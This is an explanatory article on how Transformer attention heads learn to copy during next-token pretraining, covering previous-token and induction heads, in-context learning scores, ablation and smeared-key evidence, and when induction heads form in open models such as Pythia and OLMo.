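# How softmax attention learns to copy during next-token pretraining, and how copying relates to in-context gradient descent

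## Attention, next-token training and learning from context

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Modern language models build on the Transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its predictions are good. The weights then stay fixed, but the model still predicts better when given more of a document, and a few worked examples of a task in the input often get it to perform that task. Researchers use the term in-context learning for better prediction that comes from information in the input, with no change to the weights.

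Some learning from context is plain copying. If an unusual surname has followed "Professor" once in a document, a trained model tends to give that surname a high probability the next time "Professor" comes up. This copying relies on attention, the only part of a Transformer that moves information from one place in the text to another.

### Tokens, the residual stream and layers

A Transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list had about 37,000 entries in Vaswani and colleagues' English–German model, and 50,257 in the OpenAI models trained for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Every token on the list has its own vector, a row of numbers (512 in the original Transformer), and the model first replaces each input token with its vector. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the model also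 needs information about position. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each token's own, computed from sines and cosines of the token's position. Many later models introduce position information in the attention step instead.

From then on, each position has a running vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. Information that one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Copying depends on this because, in the circuit that does it, a head in a later layer reads what a head in an earlier layer wrote.

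A standard layer has a set of attention heads and a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. It then applies the softmax, which attention also uses. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive numbers that add up to one.

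### One attention head

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. An attention head multiplies it by three matrices of learned weights to obtain a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i .$$

The query at position $t$ encodes what sort of position the head should draw on from there. The key at position $i$ encodes what position $i$ has to match against, and the value is the content that travels if the match is good. The score between the two positions is the dot product $q_t \cdot k_i$, which is large when query and key point the same way. In softmax attention the head converts the scores into weights and adds up the values accordingly:

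$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i .$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the result to the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position $t$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ shrinks the scores, which helps training. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, so training would change the weights very little.

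If three positions have scores (after the division) of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, the weights become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A head can therefore go from averaging over many positions to attending almost entirely to one just by scaling up its scores.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where a head takes its information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately determine what it does with that information. To copy, a head has to attend to the position that holds the useful token and add something to the residual stream that raises the probability of that same token. A layer contains several heads (eight in the original Transformer), each with its own matrices. They run in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

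Linear attention drops the exponential and the normalisation and uses the raw scores as weights:

$$o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i = W_O \Big( \sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^{\top} \Big) q_t .$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are now also 2, 1 and 0. Doubling the scores doubles the output, but the first position still has twice the weight of the second. A negative score subtracts a position's value from the output, which softmax attention cannot do because its weights are always positive.

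The right-hand form of the equation shows why engineers like linear attention. The sum in brackets is a matrix of fixed size, which the model can update token by token without keeping the earlier keys and values. The computation softmax attention needs, by contrast, grows with the square of the text's length. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) proposed a version of linear attention that differs from the formula above. It passes queries and keys through a function that keeps the weights positive, and it still divides by the sum of the weights. Theorists mostly study the formula without these additions because it is easier to analyse, so a theorem about "linear attention" may not hold for a system that engineers call by the same name.

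Softmax and linear attention are both in current use, often together. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, catalogued the publicly documented designs of major model families. They class 17 of the 27 records from 2026 as hybrids, and none of the six from 2022 and 2023. Some hybrids contain no linear attention and instead alternate full softmax attention with softmax attention over a short window. In models that combine softmax and linear attention, the two seem to have different roles. *Who Asks, Who Answers*, a 2026 paper on hybrid language models, reports that softmax attention performs the lookup while linear attention helps to build the query.

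In both formulas the sums stop at $i = t$. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents any position from drawing on a later one. Softmax attention enforces it by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before exponentiating, so that their weights are exactly zero. Linear attention leaves those terms out of the sum. The mask is needed because, during training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once. Without the mask, the head at position $t$ could read the token at $t+1$, which the model is supposed to predict.

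### Training to predict the next token

Autoregressive pretraining means training a model to predict each token of a large body of text from the tokens before it. In the notation of Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\right],$$

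where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $T$ for the length of the context, and $p_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$ for the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. The average runs over stretches of text from the training data. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 at that position. One that spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, which is roughly where an untrained model starts.

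Training then repeats the same step many times. Each step computes the loss on a batch of text, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In most runs by Kaplan and colleagues, a batch held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each update was based on about half a million predictions.

This loss depends only on the probability the model gives the right token. It doesn't specify where a head should attend or reward repeating a token, so if heads that copy appear, they must have lowered the loss on ordinary text. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion tokens of training data (31.7%) completed a pair of neighbouring tokens that had already appeared in the same context. That figure overstates the need for copying, since a model can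 learn that "the" often follows "of" without looking back. Still, it suggests that a model unable to copy would make worse predictions fairly often.

### Two measures of in-context learning

The term "in-context learning" covers two measurements that researchers have sometimes treated as one. The first is accuracy on tasks shown by examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on prompts that contained worked examples of a task (typically 10 to 100) followed by a new case to complete. On TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction and no examples, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Only the rise of about seven points can count as learning from the examples. Even that rise may not be learning, because Brown and colleagues left open whether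 the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training data.

The other measure needs no tasks. It uses the loss at a single position, averaged over many texts, and asks how far that loss falls as the context grows. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, condensed this into one number, the in-context learning score. Written so that higher is better, it is

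$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500},$$

the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. They chose the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily". Their contexts were 512 tokens long, which puts the 500th near the end, and by the 50th token a text has usually settled basic matters such as its language and the type of document. Other choices did not change their conclusions. A score of 0.1 nats means that the model gives the right token about 10% more probability, in the sense of a geometric mean, at the later position than at the earlier one.

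Olsson and colleagues' formal definition reverses the order of subtraction, so a good score is negative, although elsewhere in the same article they describe the score as above. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use the positive form and call it "token-loss difference". Researchers still use the measure, sometimes averaging over windows instead of using single positions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses positions 40 to 60 as its early window.

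Any model that uses its context will have a somewhat lower loss later in a text, because text becomes more predictable the more of it one has seen. Cagnetta and colleagues used trained models to estimate how quickly this happens. The part of the loss that more context can remove shrank roughly as a power of the context length, with an exponent of 0.325 on a collection of simple children's stories and 0.265 on Wikipedia articles, so ten times as much context removes about half of that part. A positive score therefore shows that a model uses the earlier text, but not how it does so. For example, repeating a name and working out what the document is about both lower the loss at the 500th token.

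Accuracy on examples measures a definite ability, but the result depends on which tasks the experimenter picked. It also doesn't reliably track the token-loss difference. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled selected attention heads in 12 language models, the heads that mattered most for accuracy on examples had little effect on the token-loss difference, and heads that copy showed the reverse pattern. Evidence that copying drives the token-loss difference is therefore not yet evidence that copying lets a model learn a task from examples.

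### Copying or learning

If the model does more with its context than copy, one candidate is a form of gradient descent, the method that also trains the model in the first place. Suppose a linear model predicts a target $y$ from an input $x$ as $Wx$, and has $N$ examples to fit, with squared error $L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2$. Gradient descent moves $W$ a small step in the direction in which this error falls fastest,

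$$W \leftarrow W - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top},$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each example contributes its own prediction error multiplied by its own input, and with a small enough $\eta$, repeating the step brings $W$ towards the best fit.

Pretraining uses gradient descent to change the Transformer's own weights. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) proposed that a similar process also happens inside a trained Transformer while it processes a text, with its weights fixed. In their account, the text supplies examples and the attention layers fit a small temporary model to them, and each layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. Their evidence came mainly from small attention-only models trained on regression problems, and they expected the proposal to explain only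 a limited part of what happens in larger models.

In an example from Şahin and colleagues, the right continuation of "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" is "Cairo", a word that does not appear in the prompt. A model that could only repeat earlier tokens might answer Athens or Beijing, but not Cairo. Language models can get such cases right, and they can also repeat a string of random tokens that they have seen once. Why does a model trained only to predict text learn to copy? Is copying all it does with its context, or is it the first stage of something more like learning?

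## Copying by position and copying by matching

Attention heads in a Transformer can copy by position or by matching. A previous-token head copies by position, attending from each position to the one just before, whatever the tokens are, and adding the identity of the token there to the residual stream. An induction head copies by matching. It attends to the position whose preceding token is the same as the current token, however far back that is, and raises the probability of the token it finds there. Working together across two layers, the two heads form an induction circuit, which needs both kinds of copying to repeat earlier text.

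Only the induction head makes the model repeat a token, while the previous-token head moves information from one position to the next inside the network.

### Following "a b c a b" through two layers

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, explain the circuit with the five tokens "a b c a b". The continuation should be "c", because "c" came after "b" the last time. At the start, each position holds only its own token. The previous-token head, in an earlier layer, then adds a second item to each position:

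| Position | Own token | Added by the previous-token head | Does the added item equal the current token, "b"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | start-of-text marker | no |
| 2 | b | a | no |
| 3 | c | b | yes |
| 4 | a | c | no |
| 5 | b | a | no |

The induction head, in a later layer, now works out the prediction at position 5. Its query encodes the current token, "b". Its keys encode the added items, and only the key at position 3 matches. If the match has an attention score of 5 and the other four positions have 0, the softmax gives position 3 a weight of about 0.97. The value at position 3 encodes that position's own token, "c", so the head writes a vector that raises the model's output score for "c". (The usual name for a token's output score, before the final softmax, is its logit.)

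A head that compared the current token with each position's own token would attend to position 2, or to position 5 itself, and repeat "b". The circuit avoids this because each position's key encodes the previous token.

At position 3 the current token, "c", has not appeared before, so no key matches, but the softmax weights must still add up to one. Elhage and colleagues found that in this case their induction heads attend to the first token, where the value vector is small, and so add almost nothing. When several keys match, a head that scores them equally divides its attention equally among them. Theorists often use a stricter version of the task, in which the answer is the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token.

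### Where a head looks and what it writes

Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the formulas for one attention head combine into two products of matrices:

$$q_t \cdot k_i = x_t^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,x_i, \qquad \text{contribution of position } i = a_{t,i}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_i .$$

The head uses the first product to compute where it attends, and Elhage and colleagues call this computation the query-key circuit. It uses the second product to compute what it writes, and they call this computation the output-value circuit. The two circuits can read different parts of the same residual stream, and an induction head depends on this.

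Let $e_i$ be the original vector of the token at position $i$, and $P$ the product $W_O W_V$ of the previous-token head. If that head attends only to the preceding position, and we ignore everything else in the layer, the residual stream afterwards is $x_i = e_i + P e_{i-1}$. Write $M$ for the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ of the induction head. When its query reads only the current token, its score for position $i$ is

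$$e_t^{\top} M x_i \;=\; e_t^{\top} M e_i \;+\; e_t^{\top} M P\, e_{i-1}.$$

The term with $e_i$ compares the current token with the token at position $i$, and the term with $e_{i-1}$ compares it with the token at position $i-1$. For an induction head, the $e_{i-1}$ term has to be large when the two tokens are the same, and the $e_i$ term has to stay small. The output-value circuit reads $e_i$ instead. In the example, the head copies only the "c" at position 3, which has no influence on where the head attends.

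For this to work, $P$ has to write the preceding token into residual stream directions different from those that hold the position's own token. Otherwise position 3 would hold a blend of "b" and "c" with no sign of which came first. The residual stream usually has room for both, since it has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a single head typically reads and writes 64 or 128.

When a later head reads what an earlier head wrote, Elhage and colleagues call this composition. It can affect the later head's queries, keys or values. The circuit above uses the keys, but Olsson and colleagues report signs of another circuit in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, that uses the queries. In that circuit, an earlier head attends from position 5 back to position 2, the previous "b", and copies the position number, 2, into position 5. The induction head shifts this number forward by one and attends to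 position 3, so the output is again "c". This circuit doesn't need a previous-token head, but it works only in models that store position information in the residual stream.

### Position and content in a trained model

Fittschen and colleagues took apart a 12-layer model with 127 million weights, trained on 100 million words of English. It uses rotary position encoding, which splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly from one position to the next, others hardly at all. If a head's queries and keys are the same for every token, its score depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between two positions:

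$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_{p=1}^{32} A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p),$$

where $\theta_p$ is the rotation speed of pair $p$, $A_p$ its strength and $\varphi_p$ the angle by which the key leads the query. A pair with $\varphi_p = \theta_p$ contributes most at a distance of exactly one.

The model's two previous-token heads come close to this ideal. Their queries and keys were 97 to 98% constant across tokens, and they gave the preceding token 0.99 and 0.96 of their attention. Zeroing the fast-turning pairs in the stronger head reduced its attention to the preceding token to 0.08. The four induction heads had 84 to 88% of their queries and keys on the slowest pairs, where the comparison depends almost entirely on content rather than position. Zeroing both previous-token heads reduced one induction head's attention to the correct token from 0.70 to 0.01.

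The researchers also wrote the circuit by hand into a model with random weights. Before any training, its induction heads gave the correct token 0.74 to 0.81 of their attention. The researchers had to add supporting parts in the first layer, including a constant signal that lets the previous-token heads ignore which token they are looking at. These results come from one small architecture, and larger models may copy differently. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) shows the same division between layers in theory, with a two-layer construction whose first layer doesn't need to compare content and whose second layer doesn't need information about position.

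The previous-token head fits its definition better than the induction head fits its own. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a test of this in two-layer attention-only models, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' article. His team replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. Attending only to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending only to exact one-token matches or to the first token preserved about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. So even in very small models, "find the same token and copy what came next" leaves out a good part of what an induction head does.

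### Why one ordinary layer is not enough

In the first layer, position 3 of "a b c a b" holds only "c" and perhaps its place in the sequence. The query at position 5 holds "b". Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the two have no information in common at this stage, so the attention score between them can't reflect that "b" came just before "c". Adding more heads to the same layer doesn't help. One head could find the earlier "b" at position 2, but the heads run in parallel, so another head can't use that result to find position 3.

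That argument covers only a single head's attention score, so it doesn't rule out a one-layer model that reaches the right answer by combining many heads. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) closes most of this gap with a proof about communication. Suppose Alice has $k$ bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If only Alice can send a message, she has to send at least $k$ bits. To turn this into a copying task, Alice's bits are written in a row, and Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others. The sequence ends with another question mark. A model that solves the copying task must output the bit that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

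In a one-layer model, each head's output is a ratio of two sums over positions, and Alice's tokens contribute separately from Bob's. Alice can therefore send Bob the rounded totals for her tokens, and he can finish the computation. With $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision, her message takes roughly $hmp$ bits. It can't be shorter than $k$ bits, so $hmp$ has to grow at least in proportion to the input length $n$. The argument fails with a second layer, because after a previous-token head has run, each of Alice's positions also contains Bob's symbol. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows only with $\log n$, provided the vocabulary is no larger than $n$. Papers therefore call the one-layer requirement "exponentially" larger, although it is only linear in $n$.

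The theorem leaves an exception for extremely wide layers. For example, if the residual stream had a separate slot for every position, a head could attend evenly to the whole text and bring each token into its own slot at the current position. A large enough feed-forward network could then look up the answer, so the model would copy correctly without an induction head.

The bound is also too loose to explain why ordinary one-layer models fail. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and contexts of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ is about 147,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out a one-layer solution at that length. Yet their one-layer models never formed induction heads, and the simple argument about missing information explains this better.

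### Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers measure the two halves of the definition separately. The prefix-matching score concerns where a head looks. Take a sequence of $n$ random tokens, repeat it once, and average the attention that the head gives, from each token in the repeat, to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write this as

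$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=n+1}^{2n} a_{t,\;t-n+1}.$$

The earlier occurrence is at position $t-n$, and the token to copy is at $t-n+1$. A perfect head scores 1. Fittschen and colleagues used sequences of 128 tokens, put the chance level at 1/128 (about 0.008), and counted a head as an induction head if it scored above 0.3. That cut-off is a convention, because scores vary continuously.

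The copying score measures how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues convert the head's output into changes in the logits, subtract the average change and discard any negative values that remain. They then compare the increase for the attended token with the total increase for all tokens in the sample, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. Elhage and colleagues had earlier computed a similar score from the weights alone. They take the matrix that maps each attended token to its effect on every logit, and divide the sum of its eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. Positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, because some tokens can lower their own logits even when every eigenvalue is positive.

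The prefix-matching score uses random tokens because, in ordinary text, a head can attend to the right place for other reasons. A head at "Barack" might attend to an earlier "Obama" only because "Obama" plausibly follows "Barack". Among random tokens, no continuation is more plausible than any other, so repetition is the only useful clue.

The drawback is that the test is very unlike the text the model normally processes. The LessWrong forum post *some common confusion about induction heads* argues that some heads may do complicated things with natural text and fall back on exact repetition when the text offers nothing else they can use. It also warns against confusing two definitions. Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism in small models, whereas Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. A high score in a large model therefore establishes the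 behaviour, but not that a previous-token head supplies the keys.

### Hard cases

A model can complete "Barack" with "Obama" from a memorised pair, without copying. Elhage and colleagues found that models store such pairs in the direct path from a token's vector to the output, which bypasses attention. The model can therefore make this prediction even if neither name appeared earlier in the text. If "Barack" was earlier followed by "Smith", the stored pair raises the probability of "Obama", while an induction head raises the probability of "Smith". Stored pairs don't help the model predict random tokens.

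A head can also copy without matching. In one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads scored as clearly copying, but none was an induction head. They attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raised the probability of predicting them. On random tokens, such a head should not favor the token after the match, so its prefix-matching score should stay near chance. These heads can imitate induction when a single token contains both halves of the pattern. The models' tokenizer encoded " Ralph", with a leading space, as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". From "R", some heads attended to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

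Heads that match similar tokens are harder to classify. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that, while the model reads a translation, attends to the word in the earlier version whose equivalent should come next. The same head has a prefix-matching score of 0.85. Identical tokens are the extreme case of similar ones, so a head that matches loosely can also score high on a test of exact matching, and the score doesn't show how loosely it matches. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) therefore scores the copying of exact tokens and the copying of meanings separately, and finds a few heads in each model that rank high on both.

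The same translation head has a copying score of only 0.20. It attends to the right position but does little to raise the logit of the token there. Olsson and colleagues still count it as an induction head, and suspect that later layers process its output further. The copying score would not capture that processing, because it measures only the head's direct effect on the logits. Aoyama and colleagues note this limitation in their version of the score. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of a small GPT-2 model, found other heads that lower the logit of the correct next token on repeated random sequences.

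The number of induction heads a study finds therefore depends on whether it requires both scores. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required both when testing all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and only seven passed both thresholds. Many studies report prefix matching alone. Aoyama and colleagues do this in their main results because the two scores were highly correlated in their models, but a high prefix-matching score shows only that a head attends to the right position.

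## Evidence that language models learn to copy early in pretraining

In the founding study of when copying heads form, Olsson and colleagues (2022) saved snapshots of the weights of 34 Transformers throughout training. For each snapshot, they measured the loss on the same 10,000 stretches of text and scored attention heads for prefix matching and copying. In the small models, they also removed heads one at a time and measured the loss after each of more than 50,000 removals.

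Most of the models were small, with one to six layers, and some had attention but no feed-forward networks. The researchers trained them on about 10 billion tokens of web text, books and code, and kept 200 snapshots of each model. Six larger models, from 13 million to 13 billion weights, came from other projects at Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers worked. These had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, taken at intervals that doubled each time.

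### Three changes in the same window

Early in training, the in-context learning score of every model with more than one layer jumped from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, then stayed level for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues place the jump between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or 1 to 2% of the way through training for the large models. Their technical description of the small models gives 1 to 3 billion, so these boundaries are rough. Before the jump, a model's loss more or less stopped falling after the 50th token of a text, whereas after the jump it kept falling at later tokens.

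Some heads' prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump. Loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, but at the bump it fell faster for a while. The researchers found no other point in training where this happened. The curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so a change is visible only if it affects many of them. Learning arithmetic, for example, would not be visible. The one-layer models formed no induction heads, their prefix-matching scores stayed low, and their loss curves had no bump.

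The researchers also looked at how individual predictions changed in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the jump, a model was much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The mistake is stronger evidence of copying than the improvement, because many kinds of progress could help with "Dursleys", but it is hard to see why a model would get worse at "Potter" unless it had started to repeat earlier text. Olsson and colleagues offer this single passage only as an illustration.

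Surprisingly, the score ends up at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion weights. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Its losses at the 50th and 500th tokens are therefore lower by similar amounts, so the difference between them, which is the score, hardly changes.

### What else could explain the jump

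Olsson and colleagues grade this evidence as correlational and name several confounds. The most serious is that the jump may mark the point at which a model first learns to combine layers, which it must do to form a two-layer induction circuit. Other circuits built from several heads would then appear at the same time and might account for part of the better score. One-layer models would lack those circuits too, so comparing against them doesn't rule out this explanation.

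Timing is also harder to judge in the large models. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling, so only one or two snapshots taken at doubling intervals can fall inside it. Two changes that fall between the same pair of snapshots may still have happened at quite different times. A constant score after the jump also doesn't prove that the same mechanism produces it throughout. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so maintaining the same gap between it and the loss at the 500th probably gets harder, and new mechanisms may contribute.

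The training schedule is another possible cause of the change. Olsson and colleagues reduced weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, at about 5 billion tokens, after the change in the small models. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. They don't think the schedule triggered the change, but this warm-up ended within the range of 1 to 3 billion tokens that they give for the small models.

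Olsson and colleagues note that all models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could have triggered the change in all of them. This is less likely because small models trained only on books also went through the change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which induction heads kept developing when 95% of the training samples were masked during a 100-step window around their emergence.

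### A one-layer model that can copy

To get beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that copying would be easier to learn. What an ordinary one-layer model lacks is a key that reflects the preceding token. In what they call the "smeared key" architecture, each head mixes the key at a position with the key at the position before:

$$\tilde{k}_i = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_i + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{i-1}.$$

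Training adjusts $\alpha$ separately for each head, and the function $\sigma$ converts it into a value between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 1, the head uses ordinary keys, and when it is 0, each position uses the preceding token's key. The first token's key does not change.

Take "a b c a b" again, where the right continuation is "c". Suppose that a head's query for "b" scores $s$ against the key of a "b" and zero against the key of any other token. With smeared keys, its scores from position 5 are

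$$\text{position 3: } (1-\sigma)\,s, \qquad \text{positions 2 and 5: } \sigma s, \qquad \text{positions 1 and 4: } 0,$$

with $\sigma$ short for $\sigma(\alpha)$. Position 3 wins as soon as $\sigma$ is below one half, and it wins most clearly when $\sigma$ is close to zero. The values are not smeared, so position 3 still supplies "c", and the head copies the right token. A single layer can now do the work of the two-layer circuit, because the architecture itself does the previous-token head's job.

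With smeared keys, the one-layer model showed the jump that ordinary one-layer models do not show, and the two-layer model showed it earlier than a control model with the same training. Olsson and colleagues had reasoned that if induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement would come early and the rest at the usual time. They report instead that the timing of the improvement shifted with that of the induction heads.

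This result weakens the common-cause explanation, at least for the smallest models. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so learning to combine layers can't have caused its jump. But smeared keys help any head that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, including one that matches loosely or matches something other than an exact repeat. The experiment also covers only one- and two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues rate it as interventional evidence that is of medium strength for small models and weak for large ones. They conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large rise in the score.

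### Removing heads

Changing the keys before training tests what allows the jump to happen, while removing a head after training, called ablation, tests whether the finished model needs that head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, also draws this distinction. In their ablations, Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero but kept the attention weights of all later heads as they were in the intact model.

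With its attention weights fixed, an induction head still attends to the right position after ablation of the previous-token head. The main results therefore measure the content each head passes on, and they probably understate the importance of previous-token heads.

In the small attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the jump until the end of training. Removing most of the other heads raised the score. Olsson and colleagues' explanation is that a model can often predict a token from either general knowledge of the language or earlier text. Damaging the model's ability to use general knowledge leaves more for the earlier text to contribute, so the difference in loss between early and late positions grows even though the model gets worse overall.

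They also tested whether removing a head reversed the changes in loss that occurred during the jump. For each of 10,000 tokens, they compared the change in loss between the start and end of the jump with the change after ablating the head. Removing an induction head tended to push the losses back towards their pattern before the jump.

The small models with feed-forward networks gave less clear results. In the six-layer model, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score, and in the four-layer model the effects were much less concentrated in a few heads. Feed-forward networks can also process the heads' output, so the effect of removing a head no longer equals its share of the total. The attention-only models had an exception too. The six-layer model developed a head late in training that was not an induction head, but removing it had an effect similar to reversing the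 jump. The researchers couldn't explain this.

The six large models had no ablations at all. The number of heads grows with model size, and so does the cost of testing each one, so a full set of ablations becomes expensive quickly. Olsson and colleagues grade their evidence as follows for the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large |
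|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and score rise together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Ablation | strong, causal | strong, causal | none |

For the bolder claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, they lower only the grade for ablations in small models with feed-forward networks, from strong to medium.

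### Formation times in later models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) later looked for the same heads in three other open models with saved checkpoints, each of which uses about a billion weights per token. Pythia 1B trained on a text collection called the Pile, while OLMo 1B and OLMoE trained on another called DCLM. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its seven billion weights for any one token.

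Xu built 2,000 test sequences of random filler, each containing a pair of random tokens, A B, and then a second A later in the sequence. A head counted as an induction head if its attention from the second A to B was at least 50 times its average attention to other positions. This test measures only where a head attends. The table gives the first checkpoint at which at least three heads passed, and the checkpoint before it.

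| Model | Total training tokens | Three induction heads by | Previous checkpoint tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 6 billion | 1.1 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 23 billion | 10 billion |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | 20 billion | none |

These times are upper bounds. OLMoE's induction heads were already present at its first published checkpoint, so they may have formed much earlier. In Pythia 1B, the strongest induction head went from about 4 times the average attention at 1.1 billion tokens to 172 times at 6.3 billion, but the checkpoints in Xu's set don't show how abrupt the rise was. The times in the table are about 2%, 0.8% and 0.4% of training.

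More closely spaced checkpoints exist for smaller Pythia models. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) followed the versions with 160 million and 410 million weights and found that induction heads formed sharply between 1 and 4 billion tokens, which overlaps with both ranges given by Olsson and colleagues. The public checkpoints were still too coarse for *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which retrained the smallest Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps. In that run, the heads that would become induction heads scored increasingly high on the usual test, while the other heads stayed inactive.

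Induction heads can form well before a model has trained on a few billion tokens. In Fittschen and colleagues' 127-million-parameter model, they formed after only 15 to 30 million words. How soon they appear depends on the text and the training settings.

### The heads change, but copying stays

Xu found that many induction heads don't keep their role through training. In each of the three models, the first set of heads to pass the test and the set that passed at the end of training had only about a third of their combined members in common. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads gave the right position 165 and 156 times the average attention when they first passed. By the end, the first gave it 3 times the average and the second gave it only the average. In OLMo, the two sets differed only because more heads passed later.

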